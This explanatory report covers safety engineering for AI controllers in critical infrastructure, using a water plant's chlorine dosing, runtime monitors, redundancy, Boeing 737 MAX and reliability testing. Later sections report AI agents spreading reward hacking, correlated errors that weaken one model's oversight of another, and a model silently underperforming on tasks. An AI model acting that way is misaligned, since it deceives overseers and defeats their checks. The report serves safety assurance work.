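For the fourth step, *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) provides a diagram of causes to check, including a controller with a wrong model of the process, missing or late feedback, and a second controller that issues conflicting commands.

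Delayed feedback could easily cause a chlorine overdose at the water plant. At night, when people use little water, it flows slowly from the pump to the sensor. If the developers trained the controller mostly on daytime data, it may raise the dose, find no change in the reading, and raise it again before the extra chlorine reaches the sensor.

Maintenance could also cause an overdose. If a technician takes the controller's sensor out of the pipe and rinses it in clean water, the sensor correctly measures no chlorine, the controller raises the dose as designed, and the pump delivers it. The cut-off will stop the pump if its own sensor is still in the pipe, but a technician on a cleaning round may well have removed both. A simple rule that holds the dose at a fixed safe value while either sensor is out would prevent this.

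The same questions apply to the NATS failure. The command to disconnect was harmful when only one plan was at fault, as was the command to resend the plan once that plan had already stopped the software. The CAA's panel found that both systems were working as designed while they repeated this cycle.

Leveson and Thomas say that, in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They are advocating their own method, and their handbook supports the claim only with workshop presentations. STPA deliberately considers the worst case, so it does not estimate how likely an accident is. A utility should therefore use STPA to find dangerous situations and a fault tree to estimate their rates where those rates are meaningful. A benefit office rarely has useful failure rates for its rules, so it would probably learn more from STPA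 alone.

### From a tolerable accident rate to a requirement

The engineers now know what the cut-off has to stop, and they can calculate how reliable it must be. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protection system doesn't work when something calls on it. Multiplying it by the number of dangerous commands a year gives the number of accidents a year. The engineers can turn this around, as in the formula in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a support page from a maker of industrial controls:

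required probability of failure on demand = tolerable accidents per year ÷ dangerous commands per year

For the water utility, dividing 0.0001 accidents a year by 0.5 dangerous commands a year gives 0.0002, or one failure in 5,000.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts such requirements into four bands called safety integrity levels. PR electronics, an instrument manufacturer, lists the ranges:

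| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Divides the accident rate by | Dangerous failures per hour, if the system acts often or continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Under HSE's definition, the second column applies to systems that have to act no more than once a year, so it covers the chlorine cut-off. The required 0.0002 is near the strict end of level 3.

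Switching to the learned controller also adds the expense of buying and maintaining a higher level of protection. If the present controller commands a dangerous dose once in 20 years, the same division gives 0.002, which is only level 2. HSE would let the utility claim a rate that low only if it treated the controller itself as a safety system. Otherwise, the lowest rate HSE accepts is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, which still gives level 2. The utility should weigh the added expense against any chlorine the learned controller saves.

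The result depends on the figure of 0.5 dangerous commands a year being right. If the engineers had left out the sensor-cleaning mistake, and it happened once in ten years, the actual rate would be 0.6 a year and the requirement would tighten to about 0.00017.

The 0.0002 allowance also has to cover the whole chain from sensor to pump. A failure anywhere in the chain defeats the cut-off, so the engineers add up the failure probabilities of its parts, as Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Instrumented Systems Used in Safety Significant and Hazardous Processes Design Guidance* (2014) does. The utility might allow 0.00005 for the sensor, 0.00005 for the logic and 0.0001 for the relay. A part with a level 3 certificate can still exceed these limits. For example, a logic unit with a failure probability of 0.0009 qualifies for level 3, but that is more than four times the allowance for the whole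 chain.

Staff alone cannot meet the requirement either. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the right action about once in ten times, and once in 100 at best. But if an operator also checks for overdoses, the cut-off can be less reliable. For process plants, the standards body IEC (2003) allows designers to combine lower-level systems to do the work of a higher-level one, and advises them to avoid level 4 because it is so hard to achieve and maintain. If the cut-off fails twice in 1,000 times, and an operator who tests the water in the storage tank misses one overdose in ten, both fail together 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002 of the time, or twice in 10,000.

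Multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. An operator who checks the tank using the cut-off's sensor would get the same false reading and send the water on to 400,000 people.

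## Designing the system to fail without disaster

The equipment around the water utility's learned controller is allowed to miss at most 2 in every 10,000 dangerous commands. A better controller would allow a looser target, but the engineers could not show how much looser. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote in 2024 that no method existed for quantifying how often an AI component fails, which is why the water example has to assume a failure rate for the controller. They suggest the reliability may have to come from the design of the system around the AI.

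### Separate protection from control

The chlorine cut-off should have its own sensor, power supply and logic. It should also have no network connection through which the controller, or an intruder who has taken it over, could change the cut-off's limit.

Separating the protection system from the control system prevents shared failures and also keeps the protection system small enough to check. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2012) gives the example of the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada, where the safety systems had tens of thousands of lines of code and the control system had hundreds of thousands. The work of checking software grows much faster than its length. Engineers can verify a small program mathematically, but not after merging it with a large one. Dividing the large program into modules doesn't solve this, because engineers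 must also check how the modules interact.

Canadian rules require nuclear plants to keep their safety and control systems completely separate. Wassyng and colleagues reported that manufacturers were pressing to relax such rules. A combined system needs fewer sensors and cables, so a supplier may well offer the utility a safety cut-off that runs as a module inside the controller's software. The utility should refuse, because one software fault could then cause a dangerous failure and also disable the cut-off.

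### Limit how far and how fast the controller can act

A system can be safe even if one part of it is not. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a pump that lets patients control their own painkiller after major surgery by pressing a button. Nobody can verify that a patient will press it sensibly, so the pump limits the dose however often they press. The nuclear regulators recommend the same approach for AI. If conventional equipment restricts the AI to a range in which every output is safe, the AI's unexpected failures do much less harm.

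No single range is safe for chlorine. Suppose the concentration must not exceed 4 milligrams per litre, and 70 cubic metres of water pass the pump each minute by day but 20 at night. A daytime storm may require 3 milligrams per litre, which takes 210 grams of chlorine a minute. At night, the same 210 grams a minute would raise the concentration to 10.5 milligrams per litre. The upper limit on grams per minute must therefore change with the flow, which requires a working flow meter.

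A speed limit on the controller's changes gives people and equipment time to react. Suppose the controller may change the chlorine pump's rate, measured in grams per minute, by at most 4 each minute. At night, a normal dose of 1 milligram per litre takes 20 grams per minute and the 4-milligram limit is reached at 80, so a faulty controller would need at least 15 minutes to reach it. But raising the daytime dose from 1 to 3 milligrams per litre would take 35 minutes at the same speed, and dirty water may get too little chlorine during that time. The engineers may need to let the pump rate change faster when more water is flowing.

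### Put a simple monitor in between

Fixed limits can't account for everything that makes a command dangerous. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed a more flexible arrangement, the Simplex architecture, which Sha described again in a 2001 paper. Simplex combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple fallback controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that decides which of the two controls the plant.

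Sha explains the idea with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is unverified and a slow one that has been proved correct. The system runs the fast program and checks that its output is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, with a sophisticated new flight controller and a simpler one based on the control rules of the older 747. The new controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

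When a monitor checks a chlorine dosing command, it only has to confirm that the fallback could still keep the water safe afterwards. It can't check that the dose is ideal, as it could check that a list is sorted, because nobody knows the ideal dose. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it is too late to brake, so a monitor would have to step in earlier, while the brakes could still stop the car.

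For the utility, the fallback could be a conventional controller that sets the dose in proportion to the flow. Suppose the monitor checks once a minute, and the engineers have found that the flow never drops by more than a quarter in that time. One night the learned controller keeps raising the dose because the extra chlorine has not yet reached its sensor. The pump is delivering 58 grams a minute, or 2.9 milligrams per litre. The next cycle goes like this:

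1. The monitor reads a flow of 20 cubic metres a minute from its own meter.
2. The learned controller requests 62 grams a minute, which is within the speed limit.
3. The monitor divides 62 by 20 and gets 3.1 milligrams per litre, which is acceptable.
4. It then calculates the worst case before the next check. If the flow drops to 15 cubic metres, the concentration will be 4.1 milligrams per litre, which is over the limit.
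5. The monitor blocks the command, sounds an alarm and switches to the fallback, which reduces the pump to 20 grams a minute.
6. The fallback stays in charge until an operator hands control back. If the monitor returned control as soon as the readings looked normal, the learned controller might start raising the dose again.

The monitor would also catch the sensor-cleaning mistake, since it doesn't use the chlorine sensor.

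The blocked command would probably have done no harm, because the flow rarely drops that fast. This caution is a drawback of the design. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that a learned controller may operate only where the fallback can certainly recover. They widen this range by choosing among several fallback controllers according to the conditions, and their system for mobile robots stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults. Finding the range may be harder at a water plant. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, Foo says that engineers often have no precise model of a chemical process and may have to find its limits by experiment. The monitor's calculation will also be wrong if a main valve closes and the flow halves within a minute.

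Hobbs and colleagues also ask who checks the monitor. Advocates of Simplex answer that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, and this one needs only two divisions and two comparisons. Sha adds that engineers need to prove that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple parts, that the simple parts always run on time, and that they work despite every fault the designers planned for.

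A rescue in May 2016 shows that such a system can work. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn and the F-16 went into a dive. Software that detects imminent ground collisions levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. Hobbs and colleagues describe this case but warn that a monitor adds cost, more parts that can fail and more ways for attackers to get in. They advise against using one if a simple controller would meet the requirements. The utility should therefore reconsider whether it needs the learned controller.

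*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the same design to large AI models, which would interpret sensor data and suggest plans without directly controlling the machine. The paper is a research agenda and reports no failure rates.

The utility still needs the separate cut-off, because the monitor's flow meter could stick at a high value. The two devices work well together because the monitor calculates the concentration from the flow, while the cut-off measures it directly. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours such differences over duplicate equipment, which remains vulnerable to shared design faults. A monitor that misses one dangerous command in ten would reduce the demand on the cut-off as much as the operator's tank test does, provided it fails independently of the cut-off.

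### Choose what the system falls back to

Every design needs a state in which the system can wait until someone repairs it. Stopping is often harmful, even though it is the obvious choice.

| Function | What stopping does | Better fallback | What the fallback needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Removes most of the danger | Brake to a halt | Brakes that apply themselves if power fails |
| Reactor | Ends the chain reaction, but the fuel still gives off heat | Shut down and keep cooling | Cooling that works without the normal power supply |
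| Chlorine dosing | Prevents an overdose but lets untreated water through | Stop the chlorine pump and the flow into the storage tank | Enough good water in the tank to last until the repair |
| Electricity grid | Cuts off hospitals, water pumps and traffic signals | Keep the last safe settings and let local controls take over | Local controls that work without the central system |
| Benefit payments | Leaves people without money for food or rent | Repeat the last correct payment | A copy of the payment list outside the failed system |

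A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks that fly it in safe circles. Similarly, a benefits office can repeat last month's payments if its automated system fails. Some people will get the wrong amount, but the office can correct that later, and it gains a few weeks to find the fault. New claimants have no last payment to repeat, so the office also needs a way to pay them by hand.

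A fallback should also work when the power is off. If the cut-off has to send an electrical signal to stop the chlorine pump, a broken wire disables the cut-off. The utility should instead wire the pump to run only while the cut-off supplies a current, so that a broken wire or dead battery stops the pump. A spring can close the valve on the tank's inlet when the current stops.

This wiring makes false alarms more common, and each one uses up stored water. Too many false alarms would tempt staff to bypass the cut-off, so the utility should record them. CISA says adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for the plant to fail. It advises operators to include these in their existing safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

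### Why a backup is worth less than it seems

Suppose the utility has no monitor and wants to meet the requirement with two cut-offs, each of which fails once in 100 times. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10,000 times, which is twice as good as necessary. But some causes will disable both, such as a technician who sets the same wrong limit on each. With *p* for the failure probability of one cut-off and *b* for the beta factor (the share of its failures that also disable the other), the chance that both fail is approximately:

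b × p + ((1 − b) × p)²

The term before the plus sign covers causes that disable both cut-offs at once. The rest is the chance that each fails for its own separate reason. With p = 0.01, the results are:

| Beta factor | Chance that both fail | A dangerous dose reaches customers once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 20,000 years |
| 0.01 | 0.000198 | 10,100 years |
| 0.05 | 0.00059 | 3,400 years |
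| 0.1 | 0.00108 | 1,850 years |

At a beta factor of 0.1, the pair fails more than five times as often as the requirement allows, while at 0.01 it just passes. The utility would have trouble proving the lower figure, because it is the best score a sensor can get under IEC 61508, the standard that defines the safety integrity levels. The standard's scoring method gives sensors a beta factor between 0.01 and 0.1.

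Buying a third identical cut-off would hardly help, because with a beta factor of 0.1, shared causes alone disable all the cut-offs once in 1,000 times, however many there are. The utility could instead improve each device until it fails only about once in 500 times, or make the two devices less alike.

Identical copies of a system provide no backup against software faults. The beta factor, which is the share of failures that affect every copy, is effectively 1 for such faults, as NATS found when one flight plan stopped both of its systems. Operating experience in nuclear plants supports this. According to research cited in *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, software faults shared by identical copies are the main common-cause concern in nuclear digital control. The established defence is to use different designs.

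### Separately written programs can share mistakes

If several teams write a program separately and the system takes a majority vote, one team's mistake should not matter. This approach, called N-version programming, gives the greatest benefit if the programs fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do. (Nancy Leveson later co-wrote the STPA handbook.)

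Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million simulated inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

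Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But they failed together far more often than chance would predict, and on some inputs eight failed at once. One reason may be that some parts of a problem are difficult for everybody. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students objected that the students who wrote the experiment's programs had followed no rigorous development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that UCLA's own experiments had found few shared errors. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that the students had tested their programs before the acceptance tests, and that the programs were more reliable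 than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. Knight and Leveson also found no evidence that the UCLA study their critics relied on had tested whether programs failed independently. It had counted identical faults in the code, but different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

The evidence favours Knight and Leveson. A NASA team that included one of their critics analysed 20 programs written at four universities by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also found that failures were not independent. However, both experiments used programs written at universities, so they don't show how large the effect is in industry.

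Using different versions still improved reliability in the experiment. In the figures from the Knight and Leveson reply, an average program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, while a group of three failed on 4 in 100,000, about 17 times less often. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been nearly 500-fold, so a designer who assumed independence would have expected a system almost 30 times more reliable than the real one. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the extremely low failure rates the most critical systems require.

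Two versions of a program can also be useful without a vote. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two different programs to control its signals and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed. This works because a train can stop, but it doesn't help when both programs make the same mistake.

An easier way to make a backup different from the main system is to give it less to do. The University of Illinois lecture *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's slides, uses power steering as an example. The driver must be able to steer even if the power fails, so the car has a mechanical link. Steering with the link alone is heavy, but the link is simple and doesn't share the powered system's faults. The chlorine cut-off is a backup of this kind, since it can't set a good dose and only has to detect a dangerous one.

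### Can one AI check another?

*Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people are again experimenting with producing many versions of the same program, because LLMs have made programs so cheap to produce. An institution might also use one model to check another's decisions. Both ideas depend on the models making different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that different language models often make the same errors. The study compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a task that involved screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random wrong answers to a question with four options would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors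 in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. Models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. This matters for an institution that plans to use one model to grade another.

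The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, so comparing their answers would not reveal the error. It is not a beta factor, because it leaves out the cases where only one model is wrong. The models in these studies are now old, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions, so the exact figures may not apply to a current model that reviews benefit claims. But if errors become more alike as accuracy improves, newer models will not solve the problem just by being more accurate.

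AI agents can also lose their independence while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results. The experiments studied cheating, in which an agent gets credit for a task without doing it properly. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

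An AI checker that can read the other agents' messages may adopt the behaviour it is supposed to catch, so it should see only the evidence and the proposed decision. Even then, nobody should multiply the two models' error rates as if they were independent. An AI checker may still be useful for judgements a simple program cannot make, such as whether a letter answers a claimant's question. Where a simple check is possible, it should come first. For example, a short program can confirm that the income on a debt notice equals the sum of the payslips on file, and it will not repeat an LLM's misreading of the rules.

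### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show the danger of giving a system too much authority when it relies on one sensor. IEEE Spectrum's *How the Boeing 737 Max Disaster Looks to a Software Developer* describes the original 737 of 1967 as a fairly small aircraft with fairly small engines. The MAX had much larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

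The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In an early version, MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees and also needed a signal from an accelerometer. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report describes how Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the need for the accelerometer signal, so a single faulty sensor could trigger a much larger movement.

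The 2.5-degree limit also applied to each activation separately, with no limit on the total. If the pilots corrected the stabiliser and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS waited five seconds and moved it again. A chlorine controller would have the same flaw if it could add 4 grams every minute with no limit on the total.

On 29 October 2018 an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high, which triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 people. Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise the fault and respond within seconds.

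The US aviation regulator, the FAA, approved a redesign of MCAS in November 2020. The software now compares both sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but this isn't necessary because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The software also acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

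## Producing evidence that the system is safe enough

The water utility's design depends on two numbers that are still assumptions. The engineers assume that the learned controller commands a dangerous dose once in two years, and they need the protection around it to miss at most 2 in every 10,000 dangerous commands. Whoever approves the project should ask for evidence of both. Testing is the obvious way to get it, and simple arithmetic shows how much evidence testing can provide.

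### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the chlorine cut-off fails with probability *p* each time it has to act. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes them all, the engineers can work out how large p would have to be for such a clean record to have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n tests without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rule also works for running time, with n as the number of failure-free hours or years.

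| Claim | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| The cut-off misses at most 2 in 10,000 dangerous doses | 15,000 tests |
| The controller commands a dangerous dose at most once in two years | 6 years |
| A critical aircraft system fails at most once in a billion hours | 342,000 years |

The 15,000 tests are practical to run. A test rig could send over-chlorinated water past the sensor and check that the pump stops. At ten minutes a test, this would take about 104 days of continuous running, whereas waiting for 15,000 real dangerous commands would take 30,000 years. Protection systems act so rarely that engineers can test them much more often than they would act in service. Engineers can't speed up testing in this way for a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second.

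Two papers from 1993 explain why nobody can demonstrate the aircraft figure by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. The first failure would take more than a million years to appear on average if one copy were tested, and 114 years if 10,000 copies ran at once. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, calculates that an observer who starts with no opinion and watches a program run without failure should give only even odds that it will run for the same time again without failing. After six years without a failure, such an observer should therefore still see an even chance that the chlorine controller will command a dangerous dose in the next six.

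Large numbers of successes can be less reassuring than they sound. The NATS flight planning software had processed more than 15 million plans before one plan stopped it. By the 3/n rule, that record was compatible with a failure rate as high as one in 5 million plans, and NATS handles that many within a few years.

A good system can also fail the test. A cut-off that misses one dose in 10,000, which is twice as reliable as the utility needs, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing all 15,000 tests. If it fails once, the utility needs about 23,700 tests in total to support the same claim, and it must not change the cut-off during that time.

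Fixing faults as they appear improves software, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly 12 times as much testing less than quadrupled the average time between failures. An old study of nine large IBM products found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that removing 100 such faults prevents only a tenth as many failures as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years. A supplier's count of corrected bugs is therefore poor evidence of reliability.

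A supplier may also offer its development method as evidence. If ten earlier products built the same way all met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of missing it is far higher than one failure in 5,000. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what failure rate anyone could claim from following the practices for a given safety integrity level.

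Some respected engineers reject probabilities for design faults and think they encourage self-delusion. Others have cited the 1993 papers as proof that no software can be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set any such limit and say that what can be shown depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that quantification works in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. The chlorine cut-off is a good candidate for quantification because it is simple, rarely has to act and either stops the pump or doesn't.

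### When a clean record stops counting

The 3/n rule holds only if the tests resemble real use, the results are independent, someone judges them correctly, and nothing changes afterwards.

Zhao notes that two users of the same program can see different failure rates because one more often supplies the inputs that trigger a fault. A controller that has run for six years without a failure on a lake may do badly on a river that floods. Tests designed to find faults deliberately include a higher share of hard cases than real use does. The utility needs these tests too, but it can't estimate a failure rate from them unless it weights each case by how often it occurs in service.

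Tests run on a rig can easily fail to be independent. Repeating the same overdose fifteen thousand times would test the relay thoroughly but reveal almost nothing new about the software, which would run the same instructions each time. The engineers should vary the flow, the temperature, the speed at which chlorine rises and the state of the sensor, in the proportions found at the plant.

Poor records can mislead even an assessor who uses them cautiously. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can intervene in a self-driving car. If the log counts failures without separating needless interventions from missed dangers, an assessor may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The utility should likewise record false alarms and missed overdoses separately. It should also keep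 the readings from before each shutdown, because a safe outcome doesn't prove that the shutdown was necessary.

Software changes weaken the evidence from past testing more than anything else. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, so the cautious approach is to restart the count of failure-free operation after every change. If the supplier updates the chlorine controller every three months, no version will accumulate six years without failure. Salako and Muhammad describe statistical methods for applying some of the evidence from the old version to the new one, but these require a justified belief that the new version is at least as good as the old one.

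### A safety case for the chlorine controller

Test results support only part of the approval decision. The rest depends on a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as a step-by-step argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The developer writes the safety case and someone else reviews it.

The context of a safety claim matters as much as its number. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) calls for explicit claims because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. The utility's main claim might read: "With this version of the controller, this river and flows of 15 to 70 cubic metres a minute, a dangerous dose reaches customers at most once in 10,000 years."

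The argument is that an overdose reaches customers only if the controller commands it and the cut-off misses it. If both meet their targets, that happens at most once in 10,000 years. This figure holds only if the controller and the cut-off don't fail for the same reason, so the safety case must support that claim separately. It must also show that stopping the pump is itself safe.

| Claim | Evidence | Where a reviewer should press |
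|---|---|---|
| The controller commands a dangerous dose at most once in two years | Six clean years, real or simulated | Did the model change during that time? Does the count include mistakes in sensor cleaning? |
| The cut-off misses at most 2 in 10,000 | 15,000 varied tests of the whole chain from sensor to pump | Who chose the conditions? Do they include slow flow at night? |
| No shared cause defeats both | Wiring drawings, dependency maps, maintenance schedules | Does one technician remove both sensors on the same visit? |
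| Stopping the pump does not send untreated water to customers | Tests of the inlet valve, records of tank levels | Would the tank outlast a repair on the hottest day of the year? |
| Nothing important has changed since the tests | Change records, alarms for untested conditions | Can the supplier update the model without the utility's consent? |

The six clean years are the weakest part, because a new controller doesn't have them. The utility could replay six years of stored data, but the controller's own doses would have changed the later readings, so the utility also needs a simulation of the plant. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, leaving doubt about whether the test equipment is right. Running the controller at six similar plants for a year would avoid the need for a simulation, but one storm could affect all six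 at once, so their records would not be fully independent.

The utility could instead accept a weaker claim about the controller and strengthen the protection. After one clean year, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of three dangerous commands a year. The protection may then miss no more than one dangerous command in 30,000, which takes 90,000 clean tests to show and falls in safety integrity level 4. Adding a monitor between the controller and the pump reduces the testing needed. Thirty clean tests are enough to show that the monitor misses no more than one dangerous command in ten, and the cut-off then needs only 9,000. But testing each device separately can't show that the monitor and the cut-off fail independently, so the reviewer should examine that claim most closely.

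The example also has no margin for error. If each of the two figures comes from a method that is right 95 per cent of the time, the utility can count on both being right only 90 per cent of the time. Testing for longer, or designing for once in 30,000 years instead of 10,000, would add some margin.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* cites critics who say that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance because good ones are so hard to write or review. The risk is real, since the developer chooses which evidence to present and usually wants approval. A reviewer can reduce it by listing ways the system could cause harm, such as poisoning customers, before reading the case, then checking whether the case addresses each one.

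### What is different about learned systems

The 3/n rule doesn't depend on what is inside the system, so it is still correct for learned software, but its conditions are much harder to meet. This helps explain why the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC knew of no way in 2024 to put a failure rate on an AI component.

One reason is that nobody knows exactly which conditions the software can handle. An engineer can read a fixed rule and see which inputs it covers, but a learned controller's range depends on its training data, and outside that range it will usually still produce an answer without any warning. The nuclear regulators give the example of a camera system that learned to detect fires in an auxiliary building. An operator might want to reuse it in a room that holds safety equipment, where conditions differ. Similarly, a chlorine controller whose training data contain no drought will keep setting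 doses during one.

Conditions can also change. The regulators distinguish data drift, in which incoming data stop resembling the training data, from model drift, in which the relationship the model learned no longer holds. Model drift is harder to see: if ammonia from a new farm enters the river and reacts with the chlorine, the old dose may be wrong even though flow and cloudiness look normal. Retraining may correct the problem, but it can introduce new errors and creates a new version with no test record.

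Each test provides less evidence when the software is learned, because its workings are opaque. If a short program handles one overdose correctly in a test, an engineer can often see that the same instructions handle thousands of similar ones. With a neural network, the engineer can't be sure that a slightly different input would get a similar answer. The regulators conclude that, for most AI systems, testing alone cannot provide any significant assurance of safety.

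These problems are much smaller for a confined controller than for an LLM. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) discusses a learned controller that kept the liquid in a chemical tank at the right level. Engineers can test such a controller for its intended job if they restrict its inputs and outputs. Conventional safety systems can deal with its failures, so the safety claim rests on those systems. Bye contrasts this with an LLM that answers correctly 94 per cent of the time. Nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million, and the LLM's error rate is about 60,000 times higher.

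Tests of an LLM also rely on it trying equally hard at every task. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without saying so.

Researchers have proposed ways to fill the gap that the regulators identified. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the traditional definition of software reliability to LLMs and ties each reliability figure to a particular pattern of use. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) measures how far incoming data have moved from the training data and feeds the result into a model of how accidents happen, so the risk estimate can rise while the system is running. A large shift in the data is a good reason to fall back to a simpler controller, but this method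 would miss the ammonia if the readings looked normal. In November 2026 Zhao still described validating a complete method for LLMs as an open research task. An institution should therefore distrust any supplier that quotes a very low failure rate for a learned component without stating the conditions of use and the number of failure-free trials behind it.

### Standards, proofs and a trial run

Standards bodies have begun to adapt functional safety, the branch of engineering that IEC 61508 covers, to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), deals with AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps design safety functions. The water utility needs the part on conventional protection. Nemko, a certification company, explains that the document offers guidance and sets no requirements.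 A supplier's claim to comply with it is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

Its successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the examples. Until the requirements are final, an assessor has to apply the older standards and explain how the project deals with whatever they don't cover.

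In formal verification, a program tries to prove that no input within a stated range can make a neural network produce a forbidden output, rather than testing the network on many inputs. In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved such properties for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 artificial neurons each. In the worst case, the computation needed for common types of network grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Later tools handle much larger networks, but mostly for narrower questions, such as whether small changes to one particular input can alter the output.

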